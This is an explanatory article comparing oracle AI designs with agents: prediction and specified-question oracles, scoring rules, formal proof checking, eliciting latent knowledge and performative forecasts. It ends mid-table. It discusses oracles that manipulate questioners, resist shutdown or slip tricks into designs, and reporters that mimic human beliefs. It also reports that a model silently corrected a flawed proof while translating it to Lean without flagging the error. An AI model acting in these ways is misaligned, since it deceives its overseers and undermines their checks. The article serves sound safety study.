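# Oracle AI with limited questions: prediction oracles, specified-question oracles and their safety compared with general agents

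## What an oracle AI is, and three kinds of it

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It doesn't send emails, move money or run laboratory equipment, and people decide what to do with its answers. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and says the idea is regularly proposed as a way to make superintelligent AI safe. Simple oracles already exist. Bostrom's example is the calculator, which beats every human at arithmetic and does nothing else. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that generative models, the kind of system behind chatbots, are also oracles of a sort. The safety debate is mostly about much stronger systems, which could answer hard questions about medicine or engineering better than any expert, so that people would have trouble checking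 the answers.

(Computer scientists use the same word for something else, a black box that instantly solves a whole class of yes-or-no problems, including ones no real computer could solve. A reader's comment under Arbital's *Oracle* complains about the clash.)

Writers usually contrast an oracle with an agent, a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells you the best train from Paris to London and then books you a seat on it. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) names two capabilities, either of which is enough to make a question-answering system agentic. One is autonomous control in pursuit of a goal, where the system breaks the goal into parts, poses its own intermediate queries, revises its plan and decides when to stop. The other is access to an environment, such as files, databases or the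 web, that it can inspect or change.

An oracle can still be an agent, because "oracle" describes what a system outputs and "agent" describes how it selects that output. A system that can only produce answers might choose each one for what will happen once somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume this bad case in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, modelling the oracle as an agent that maximises a reward and would give any answer that led to its release.

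### Bostrom's other types

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the oracle alongside three other types of AI, which Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. The EA Forum defines the third type, tool AI, as AI that resembles a tool rather than an agent.

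These types of AI overlap. Bostrom allows that an oracle might be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions, and Arbital classifies oracles as a subtype of genie. Bostrom also holds that each type could more or less emulate the others, so the types differ in how people try to control them rather than in what they can ultimately achieve. He thinks a genie looks harder to control than an oracle, because if you were going to confine the genie anyway, you might have done better to give it less access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. But he warns that the safety ranking of the types is less obvious than it looks, partly because any of them may leave great power with whoever gives the orders.

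### The case for a system that only answers

Giving a very capable AI system the right goals turned out to be harder than people had expected, and oracles appealed to people as a way around the problem. An oracle can affect the world only through its answers, which people can ignore, check or get a second opinion on, while an agent can affect it through any action available to it. Answering questions also doesn't seem to require a long-term goal, since the job ends when the answer is given. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the proposal, kept hearing it put as "Why not just have the AI answer questions, instead of trying to do anything?"

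His own reply, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, was that question-answering only seems separate from goals because its machinery is hidden, and that picking the right answer out of all possible answers is already a demanding search. People still dispute whether such a search amounts to having a goal in the dangerous sense. The other half of the case, that an oracle has fewer ways to affect the world, is stronger, but an oracle may still have many. An answer can persuade people or contain a design that somebody builds, and a forecast can help bring about what it predicts.

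In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed these worries at length, including the psychological weaknesses through which an oracle might manipulate the people who question it. They concluded that oracle AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". LessWrong's entry is slightly more confident, calling it "probably" safer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the same work for its more pessimistic point, that isolating a system as an oracle does not guarantee much if its aims conflict with those of its users. These readings are compatible, because an oracle can be safer than unrestricted AI and still be far from safe. The 2012 conclusion also rests on argument alone, since nobody then had a superintelligent oracle to test.

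Misuse is a separate problem, and it gets worse as an oracle's answers improve. An oracle that works as intended will help attackers as readily as defenders, unless it can tell them apart and refuse to help the attackers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* points out that this ability requires some success at value alignment, the task of getting an AI system to respect human values. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to avoid that task by building an oracle.

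### Muehlhauser's taxonomy

*A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012) draws on an old draft by Daniel Dewey. It distinguishes proposed oracles that have goals, such as answering every question while having no other effect on the world, from systems that have no goals and work more like very clever calculators.

Muehlhauser thought goal-driven oracles were hopeless as a shortcut to safe AI, because the goal "answer questions" needs so many exceptions to be safe. The system must not seize computers by force to work out its answers, defend itself against shutdown, trick people into asking easier questions, or make the world simpler so that prediction becomes easier. He saw no way to complete this list without fully specifying human values, so he called the problem "FAI-complete", where FAI stands for friendly AI, a system whose goals fully match human ones. He meant that anybody who could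 build the safe oracle could build the friendly AI instead.

The systems without goals he divided into advisors, question-answerers and predictors.

- An advisor takes in data about the world and answers the question "what ought we to do?" Muehlhauser considers this FAI-complete as well, because a good answer requires both a formal account of human values (or a method for finding them) and a full theory of how to choose means to ends.
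- A question-answerer takes in data and any question at all. Here he poses a dilemma. Ask it what we ought to do. If it can answer, it is an advisor, with all the difficulty of building one. If it can't, then it has no grip on what people count as safe, and many of the courses of action it recommends will be dangerous.
- A predictor takes in data and produces probabilities for future data. It sounds like the tamest of the lot, but Muehlhauser worried that a powerful one would take account of its own effect on events and so favour forecasts that make themselves come true.

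His conclusion was that many of the proposals are either unsafe or as hard as building a fully aligned AI.

The dilemma about question-answerers is probably weaker than it looks, because it depends on the oracle being the last judge of safety. In practice, drug regulators require trials of a new molecule whoever or whatever proposed it. A system with no goals would have no motive to design a molecule that slips past the trials, and its bad answers would be much like a human chemist's mistakes. Some of those would still get through, and this reply fails if the system does have goals. The argument against goal-driven oracles also has a gap. A long list of exceptions is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that no shorter list would work, and some goals could be harmless in a system that can only answer questions even if they would be terrible in one that can act freely. So the taxonomy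 doesn't rule out a safe oracle, and one way to try to build one is to restrict the questions it can be asked.

### Three kinds of oracle, and one drug

A general honest oracle answers any question, even a vague one, with what it believes to be true in the sense the asker intends. It is roughly Muehlhauser's question-answerer with honesty added. A specified-question oracle accepts only questions that come with an exact test for a correct answer. A prediction oracle gives only forecasts of observable events, under conditions that could physically occur. "Specified-question oracle" and "prediction oracle" are descriptive labels, not settled terms, and usage in the literature varies. For example, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an AI oracle as a system that makes predictions to answer questions about the future, which would make every oracle a prediction oracle.

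A doctor with a general honest oracle can ask what she wants to know about a new cancer drug: "Is it good for patients?" She has not specified whether three extra months of life outweigh constant nausea, which patients she means, or what treatment they would get otherwise. The oracle has to fill in these details as she would, then truthfully tell her what it believes. If it does, she needs nothing else, but nobody could write down in advance a procedure for marking the answer right or wrong.

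With a specified-question oracle, she has to ask something like "Which listed compound scores highest on this written test?" The list might hold forty compounds, and the test might be a laboratory protocol that counts the tumour cells each compound kills in a dish and subtracts a penalty for dead liver cells. Running the protocol on all forty would show which scores highest. But whoever writes the test has to define what "good" means, and if the test measures the wrong thing, the oracle's answer can be correct even though the compound may be useless in a human body.

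A prediction oracle answers a question such as "What share of this trial's patients will be alive on 1 March 2029?" with a number that can be checked against the trial's records on that date. The number alone doesn't show whether the drug helped. To judge that, a doctor would want a second forecast, for the patients on the comparison treatment, to compare with the first. She would still have to weigh any difference against side effects such as nausea, which neither forecast covers.

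The two narrow kinds overlap. A specified-question oracle could accept the survival question, because that question comes with an exact test. But a specified-question oracle also takes questions that involve no forecast, such as finding a program that passes certain checks or a proof of a theorem. Its answer may be an entire design, which is usually much larger than a forecast and leaves a lot of room for surprises.

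Many useful forecasts depend on a condition, such as "If the trial doubles the dose next June, what share of patients will be alive on 1 March 2029?" Under the definition, a condition "could physically occur" if it could still come about, so that waiting could settle the answer. Doubling the dose next June meets this test. "If the trial had doubled the dose last June" does not, because last June is over and waiting will not show what would have happened. "If tumours obeyed different laws of chemistry" also fails, because that could never happen.

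However, a legitimate question can be about something possible that never happens. If the trial keeps the old dose, the forecast about the doubled dose can't be checked against a result. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this practical point with a medical treatment. Asking their oracle whether the treatment will work yields useful information only if, whenever the oracle's answer is graded, people actually test the treatment and report the result to the grader.

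### Training by score

That dependence on grading comes from how developers would build such a system. In training by score, they ask the system a question, a grader scores its answer by comparing it with the truth, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make better-scoring answers more likely. One round, from question to score, is an episode. In an episodic design, nothing that happens after the episode ends counts towards its score, which is one way to pursue the hope that an oracle needs no long-term goal. Both narrow kinds of oracle suit this procedure because they accept only questions with checkable answers. To score a general honest oracle, the grader would have to know what the asker meant as well as what is true.

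Some natural ways of grading forecasts teach the system to misreport its probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, provided the report does not affect the event. The best-known example is the squared-error rule. For a forecast of rain, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

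Suppose the system's true probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7.

- If it reports 0.7, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09 when it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 when it stays dry. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- If it reports 0.9, the loss is only 0.01 when it rains but 0.81 when it stays dry. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Exaggeration does pay on the rainy days. The dry days cost more than it gains. Timidity is no better: a report of 0.5 also has an expected loss of 0.25. In general, with true probability *p* and report *q*, the expected loss is

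*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.21, comes from the uncertainty itself and is the same for every report.

Suppose the loss were instead the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring. An honest forecast of 0.7 would then have an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would have an expected loss of 0.3. A system trained on this rule would learn to forecast certain rain whenever rain was more likely than not.

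Squared error is one member of a large family of scoring rules. To score a forecast *o* of any measurable quantity *F*, such as a share price, Armstrong and O'Rourke use any smooth, strictly convex curve *g* (one that bends upwards everywhere) and set the score to *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*), where *g*′ is the slope. The average score is the height, at the true mean of *F*, of the tangent to the curve at *o*. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch, so the average score is highest when *o* is the true mean. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the mean is its probability. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives a score of *F*², which the forecast cannot change, minus the squared error.

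A proper scoring rule rewards both honesty and knowledge, though it doesn't supply the knowledge. For example, one forecaster might report a 0.7 chance of rain every day, which is the correct overall chance. A second forecaster can tell apart two kinds of day: on two days in three the chance of rain is 0.95, and on the rest it is 0.2. By reporting the right chance for each day, the second forecaster gets an average loss of 0.085, against 0.21 for the first. Over many episodes, training with such a rule therefore pushes towards forecasts that are both honest and well informed.

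All these calculations assume that the chance of rain stays the same whatever anyone reports. That assumption is safe enough for weather. But a published forecast of a bank's collapse might start a run on the bank, and then *p* depends on *q* and can't be treated as a constant in the formula.

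## Precisely specified questions compared with honest answers to any question

A scoring rule compares an answer with an outcome, so somebody must decide in advance what counts as the outcome. This takes more care than it seems to, even for something as definite as survival in a drug trial.

### What an exact question contains

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, an automatic system tracks the forecast quantity using a source the designers chose beforehand, records its final value and calculates the reward. So an exact forecasting question needs a named quantity, a source that will record it, a date and a grading rule. For the cancer trial, the quantity might be the share of patients alive on 1 March 2029, as recorded in the trial's own database, with the forecast graded by squared error.

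Even this leaves gaps. Suppose the trial enrolled 400 patients, and on the day the database lists 300 as alive, 80 as dead and 20 as out of contact. The share alive is 0.75 if the missing patients count as dead, 0.79 if they are excluded and 0.80 if they count as alive. The question has to specify which of these the oracle should forecast, and what happens if the sponsor stops the trial early.

The gap is bigger for "Will this treatment work?", because perhaps nobody will test the treatment. Suppose a drug has a 0.8 chance of passing a proper trial, but there is only a 0.1 chance that anyone pays for one, and the database records a success only when a trial reports it. The chance of a recorded success is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and a well-trained oracle will answer 0.08. This is a correct forecast of what the database will record, but a doctor who read it as the chance that the drug works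 would reject a drug that would probably pass a trial.

The designers could cancel the question whenever no trial takes place. That brings the answer back to 0.8, but only if the decision to run a trial is unrelated to the drug's prospects. If sponsors pay only for trials of drugs that look promising, the oracle will forecast success among those drugs. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist on a real test whenever the answer is graded. Their design grades answers only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads them, so the answers people do read can only be as good as the grading on those occasions.

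The grading rule can also fail, even when it is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the question is "Which side effect will be the most common reason for leaving the trial, and how likely is that?", and the oracle's probabilities are 0.5 for nausea, 0.3 for fatigue and 0.2 for a rash. Under squared error, an honest forecast of probability *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for nausea but only 0.16 for a rash, so the oracle scores better by naming the rash. It would score better still by giving an honest but useless answer, such as naming hiccups and reporting a probability of almost zero.

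Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this with a different rule from the same family. The oracle receives a reward of 2*oI* − *o*², where *o* is the probability it gives to the outcome it names, and *I* is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 otherwise. An honest answer has an expected reward of *p*². That is 0.25 for nausea and 0.04 for the rash, so the oracle names the most likely outcome and still has no reason to misstate its probability.

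Some useful questions, such as which of several research projects to fund, have no obvious measure of a good answer. If you fund only the project the oracle picks, you have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the same list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick did. They allow the judgement of "better" to be entirely subjective. The question still has an exact test, because a panel will deliver a verdict, but the oracle learns to find the project that will impress the panel, which may not be the one that does the most good.

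### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics has the strictest kind of specified question. Somebody writes a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, the prover supplies a proof in the same language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking the answer doesn't require waiting for a trial or relying on a database that might be wrong. Publishing the proof also can't affect whether the theorem is true, unlike publishing a forecast about a bank, which can help bring about what it predicts.

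The prover doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains a false step. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on this when it proposes that people demand proofs from very capable AI systems, since they could check the proofs whatever the systems' aims. They would still have to trust the kernel, which is a good reason to keep it small. A hostile prover could also withhold a proof it had found, or choose which of several correct proofs to submit.

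Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at this design through an argument between two characters, Alice and Bob. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the usual set of axioms for mathematics.) Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding flaws in her proposals. She offers to isolate the AI and limit its answers to a few bits, and suggests asking it which of two policies would better get the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob objects that a system with the wrong goals could use even that answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI. Finally, Alice has the system send proofs of theorems chosen in advance to a verifier, which outputs a single 0 or 1 before being destroyed. Bob agrees that this might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless".

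Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI. He objects that its researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and that most of their work is thinking up the theorems. If they had always had Alice's box, he says, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead and their own perhaps a month ahead. Alice suggests that the system could propose theorems as well. Bob answers that this again gives it a rich channel, which it could use to slip some trick into the design of future AI systems.

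A reader's comment under the dialogue compares the box to a good SAT solver, a program that checks whether any setting of many yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions. Another comment notes that yes-or-no answers are enough to recover the setting itself. You ask whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any continues with 1, and so on. A 1,000-bit design would take about 1,000 questions.

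That makes the box more useful than Bob acknowledges, because engineers can put many design problems in this form. If the oracle has to answer every question and a verifier checks both yes and no answers, the order of the questions determines the resulting design. The danger would return if the oracle could decline to answer, because it could then steer the search towards a design it prefers.

### The mathematics of 2026

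Nobody had such a box when Bob guessed what one would be worth. OpenAI has since come fairly close to building the prover, though without Alice's precautions.

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions that experts had written to test AI systems. These were ordinary written proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct, but that experts had found a mistake in one it had earlier been confident about. In August, OpenAI released ten more results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, this time each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's usual prices for model output, according to the announcement quoted in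 Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The Navier-Stokes result followed in September. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes roughly 10,000 AI agents producing a proof that this can happen. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

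On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about three hours of heavy computing each. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Mathematicians have not confirmed these claims, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

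A day later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which reports the corrections, about 42% of the main results have a formal version. For the rest, readers have to rely on a prover that makes mistakes or check hundreds of papers themselves, a choice that Alice's verifier was supposed to spare them.

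So Alice was right that a prover could do a great deal of mathematics, but it might not be useful in Bob's sense. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes mathematicians who believed the 166-page Navier-Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it might help the field after serious rewriting. Alice's box would have given them less, because it would have output only a 1.

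None of the famous theorems in these releases protects anybody from a dangerous AI system, which is what Bob was asking for. *Provably safe systems* proposes using provers to show that software and machines meet a written safety standard, so that people can rely on what has a proof and refuse to run what doesn't. This could be valuable where engineers already know how to write the standard. They could already state "the pump never runs while the valve is shut" as a theorem, and proofs of that sort could close many of the holes that attackers use, so "useless" was too strong. But nobody knows how to write "this AI system will not harm people" in Lean, and Bob still has a point about that problem, because thinking up the theorem is most of the work.

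### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what people meant. The Navier-Stokes prize shows how hard it is to get the statement right, even for a problem that experts had studied for a quarter of a century.

The Navier-Stokes equations have an optional term for an outside force, such as gravity. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. But Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000 also accepts a breakdown under an outside force, and OpenAI's system produced one using a force contrived for the purpose. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three other mathematicians soon proved that the method cannot work without a force of this kind. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers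 the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open.

Not everyone considers the version with a force a cheat. Diego Córdoba, who had spent years on it, points out that every known fluid is under some outside force. Still, although the system correctly answered the question as written, many of the people who cared most about it had wanted a different question answered. A specified-question oracle can answer the written question instead of the intended one whenever the exact wording leaves an easier way to succeed.

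The written proof can also differ from the one the kernel checked, because people read a paper in English, the kernel checks code, and an AI system has translated between the two. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this on a small scale by asking GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to translate a proof into Lean. The theorem correctly stated that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof was wrong, because it factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a Lean proof that passed, but it had used the correct factors without pointing out the error, so the check did not test the argument the model was supposed to translate.

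They found similar mismatches in the Navier-Stokes work. One lemma limits how rough the solution of an equation can be, given how smooth the input is. In the written paper, controlling the first *m* derivatives of the solution takes *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result. The written proof ends with an infinite sum whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of a frequency, while the Lean proof uses the extra derivative to make them shrink as the inverse fourth power. Elsewhere, a bound on the fluid's pressure depends on different quantities in the two versions, and neither bound is easy to derive from the other.

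Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper's own lemmas still need ordinary review. They also prove that faithful translation of all possible mathematical texts is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no computer can solve in general. This rules out a perfect universal translator, but a careful person can still compare one paper with one file.

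Someone using an oracle should read the formal statement and treat the accompanying prose as an ungraded answer, because relying on the prose means trusting the system's honesty. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, which makes it easier to read.

### The diamond and the camera

A general honest oracle would need to be trustworthy in that way on questions with no kernel, and it would also have to work out what the asker means. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mostly set aside the second difficulty. They ask how to train a system to answer truthfully when the question is clear but its trainers can't always tell what is true.

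Their example is a vault that protects a diamond.

1. The vault has a camera and a great many moving parts, too many for a person to operate well.
2. The developers train a predictor. It takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
3. A search program tries out many sequences and picks one whose forecast footage looks good to people.
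4. Some sequences look good because the diamond is safe. Others look good because the diamond has gone and a fake sits in its place, or because something has interfered with the camera.
5. The predictor forecasts the footage correctly in all these cases. To do that when the camera is going to show a fake, it presumably has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. This is its latent knowledge.

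The developers want to get at that knowledge by asking "Is the diamond still there?" They add a reporter, an extra part that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They can train it only on scenes where they are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep giving true answers in scenes they can't follow.

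Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location and outputs whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast footage. It predicts what a person who saw them would believe and outputs that as its answer.

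| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Prediction oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | The camera will show a diamond |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | The camera will show an empty stand |
| A thief leaves a fake that no viewer could spot | A diamond | No | Yes | The camera will show a diamond |

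The training data contain only scenes like those in the top two rows, so the two reporters get identical scores, and nobody can predict which one the learning algorithm will find. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 scenes, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels by copying the mistakes, while the direct translator matches only 990 because it answers the other 10 correctly.

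Better labels would expose some bad reporters but not all of them. To produce such labels, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the scene from inside knowledge. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person might think of. If the operator uses number 9 and the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, a reporter that copied the observers would be wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, would pass, and it would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows.

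AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but a learning algorithm can pick up patterns that make good predictions without producing anything a person could follow. Training a system to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. People would then still know less than the predictor, and a reporter that simulated the best-informed person available would fail wherever that person lacked the predictor's knowledge.

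In their last attempt, they search directly for the model of the world that lets people predict the footage best, and have people adopt it. This model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", only something like the positions of particles. People using it would predict the footage very well but still not know how to label the scene.

Since better data don't settle the matter, training could reward some other feature that truthful reporters would have. The human simulator's answers depend only on what people could see, so perhaps training should favour reporters whose answers respond more to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits what a person would see. Its answers would then depend heavily on that state but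 be no more truthful.

These arguments are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible system on which it fails, because they want a method that will still work when AI systems are far more capable than people. We can't tell from them how often an actual system would become a human simulator, and truthful answers might well be easier to learn in many cases. But a developer who had trained a reporter would see the same good scores either way, so they couldn't tell from the scores whether it was answering truthfully or simulating a human. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a partial solution, in which a system may withhold things it knows but its confident answers can be trusted.

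So far the question has had a clear answer. "Is it good for patients?" would still be hard for a direct translator, because the doctor may not have decided what "good" covers. If she hasn't, she has no definite idea for the translator to translate into.

### Forecasting only the picture

Training a prediction oracle doesn't require choosing between the two reporters. Its developers ask what the camera will show, then score the forecast against what it does show. Nobody labels the answers, so there are no human beliefs for the oracle to copy by mistake. If the camera will show a convincing fake, the correct forecast is a picture of a diamond.

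The drawback is that the owner still doesn't know whether the diamond is there, because the forecast in the third row of the table is identical to the one in the first. The forecast isn't dishonest, since he asked about the picture, but it doesn't reveal anything the predictor may have inferred about the swap.

How much this matters depends on how people use the forecasts. An owner who compares three burglar alarms is unlikely to hit on a plan that fools his own camera, but a program that searches millions of plans is more likely to find one. Suppose one plan in a million protects the diamond from a clever thief, and one in 100,000 loses the diamond but makes the camera show it still in place. If the search stops at the first plan forecast to produce that picture, the diamond will be gone about ten times in eleven, even though every forecast was accurate.

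### Asking what investigators will report

The owner can get a better forecast by asking, "If a jeweller opens the vault on 1 March and tests the stone, will she report that it is a diamond?" This is still an exact question about an observable event, but a jeweller can usually detect a good fake that a camera can't, so the answer gets much closer to what he wants to know. Similarly, instead of asking whether a drug damages the liver, a doctor can ask what a panel of pathologists will write after examining tissue samples.

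The oracle can be graded only if jewellers inspect some of the vaults. If the owner has many vaults, he can have one in twenty opened, chosen at random, and grade only those forecasts. Because the choice is random, a forecast of what the jeweller would find is as good a guide to the vaults that stay shut as to the ones that are opened. If he sends her only to vaults that already look suspicious, he has the same problem as the sponsors who test only promising drugs.

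The oracle is still only forecasting what the jeweller will report, though. If the fake is good enough to deceive her, or if the thief has paid her, the correct forecast is that she will say "diamond". The oracle is then acting as the human simulator with a better-informed human, and the scoring rule now rewards it for doing so. Christiano and colleagues discuss the similar idea of adding more cameras and sensors. They think it sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against sufficiently clever plans and because they dislike adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

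Waiting for later investigators helps with some of these problems, because in twenty years people will have better instruments and a bribe may have come to light. But a grade given in twenty years is far too late to train the oracle on questions of that kind, and some of the evidence will be gone by then. The owner could instead ask what investigators with the instruments of 2046 would find if they opened the vault today, but nobody could ever grade the answer, because nobody has those instruments today.

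The method is probably good enough for most ordinary purposes, because few fakes pass a competent test and few thieves plan for a random inspection. The method is much weaker when the owner feeds the forecasts into a powerful search for plans, because the search will favour any plan that satisfies the jeweller, including plans that deceive her. It also can't reveal a fact that leaves no trace for any investigator to find, even if the predictor has inferred it.

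## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Forecasts change many events because people read them and act, though a jeweller who opens a vault will find the same stone whatever anyone forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the event it forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, they describe a lender whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The lender covers the risk by charging a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

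A forecast's influence on events can be welcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the driver brakes in time, the forecast turns out false because the warning helped prevent the collision. Influence becomes a problem when a forecaster can improve its score by changing events in ways nobody asked for.

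Let *f*(*p*) be the event's probability after somebody publishes forecast *p*. For tomorrow's rain, *f* is constant, because publishing a forecast doesn't affect the weather. A forecast is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. There may be one such forecast, several or none. Suppose a river will flood a town with probability 0.8, but the council raises the levee whenever the published forecast is 0.5 or more, which cuts the probability to 0.1. No forecast is then self-consistent, because any forecast below 0.5 is too low and any other is too high.

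### From election polls to machine learning

Social scientists worried that forecasts could change their own outcomes long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Two papers from 1954 reached more hopeful conclusions, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on the price of a commodity (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon on election polls. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, to show that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

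For a single probability, a graph of *f*(*p*) against *p* shows why. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve can't be below the diagonal at *p* = 0 or above it at *p* = 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. The flood has no such forecast because the council's policy makes *f* jump at 0.5.

Finding a correct forecast is much harder than knowing that one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the entire reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of markets and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

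Perdomo handles the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the flood example, it could publish a forecast just under 0.5 four times in seven and exactly 0.5 the other three. Floods would then follow half of them, so "about 0.5" would be right on average. He proves that a learning algorithm can always find such forecasts with a reasonable amount of data, however erratically people react. But he also shows that they can be nearly useless. A resident who reads "about 0.5" can't tell whether the river has a 0.8 or a 0.1 chance of flooding.

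The 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning and distinguished two goals that are the same when forecasts don't affect outcomes. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when you score every model on the outcomes that follow the stable model's deployment. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when you score each model on the outcomes that it would itself produce. With a proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones, but the optimal forecast can be quite different.

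### A bank that fails more often when people expect it to

Suppose an oracle publishes a probability *p* that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails with probability *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 0 still leaves a 0.1 chance of failure, and a forecast of 1 leads enough depositors to withdraw their money that the chance rises to 0.7. Solving *p* = 0.1 + 0.6*p* gives *p* = 0.25, the only self-consistent forecast.

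The earlier formula for squared error still holds if *f*(*p*) replaces the fixed probability:

expected loss = *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*f*(*p*) − *p*)².

A forecaster predicting rain could reduce only the penalty for misreporting, but its report about the bank also changes the loss from uncertainty, because the report affects what happens to the bank.

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Loss from uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Expected loss |
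|---|---|---|---|---|
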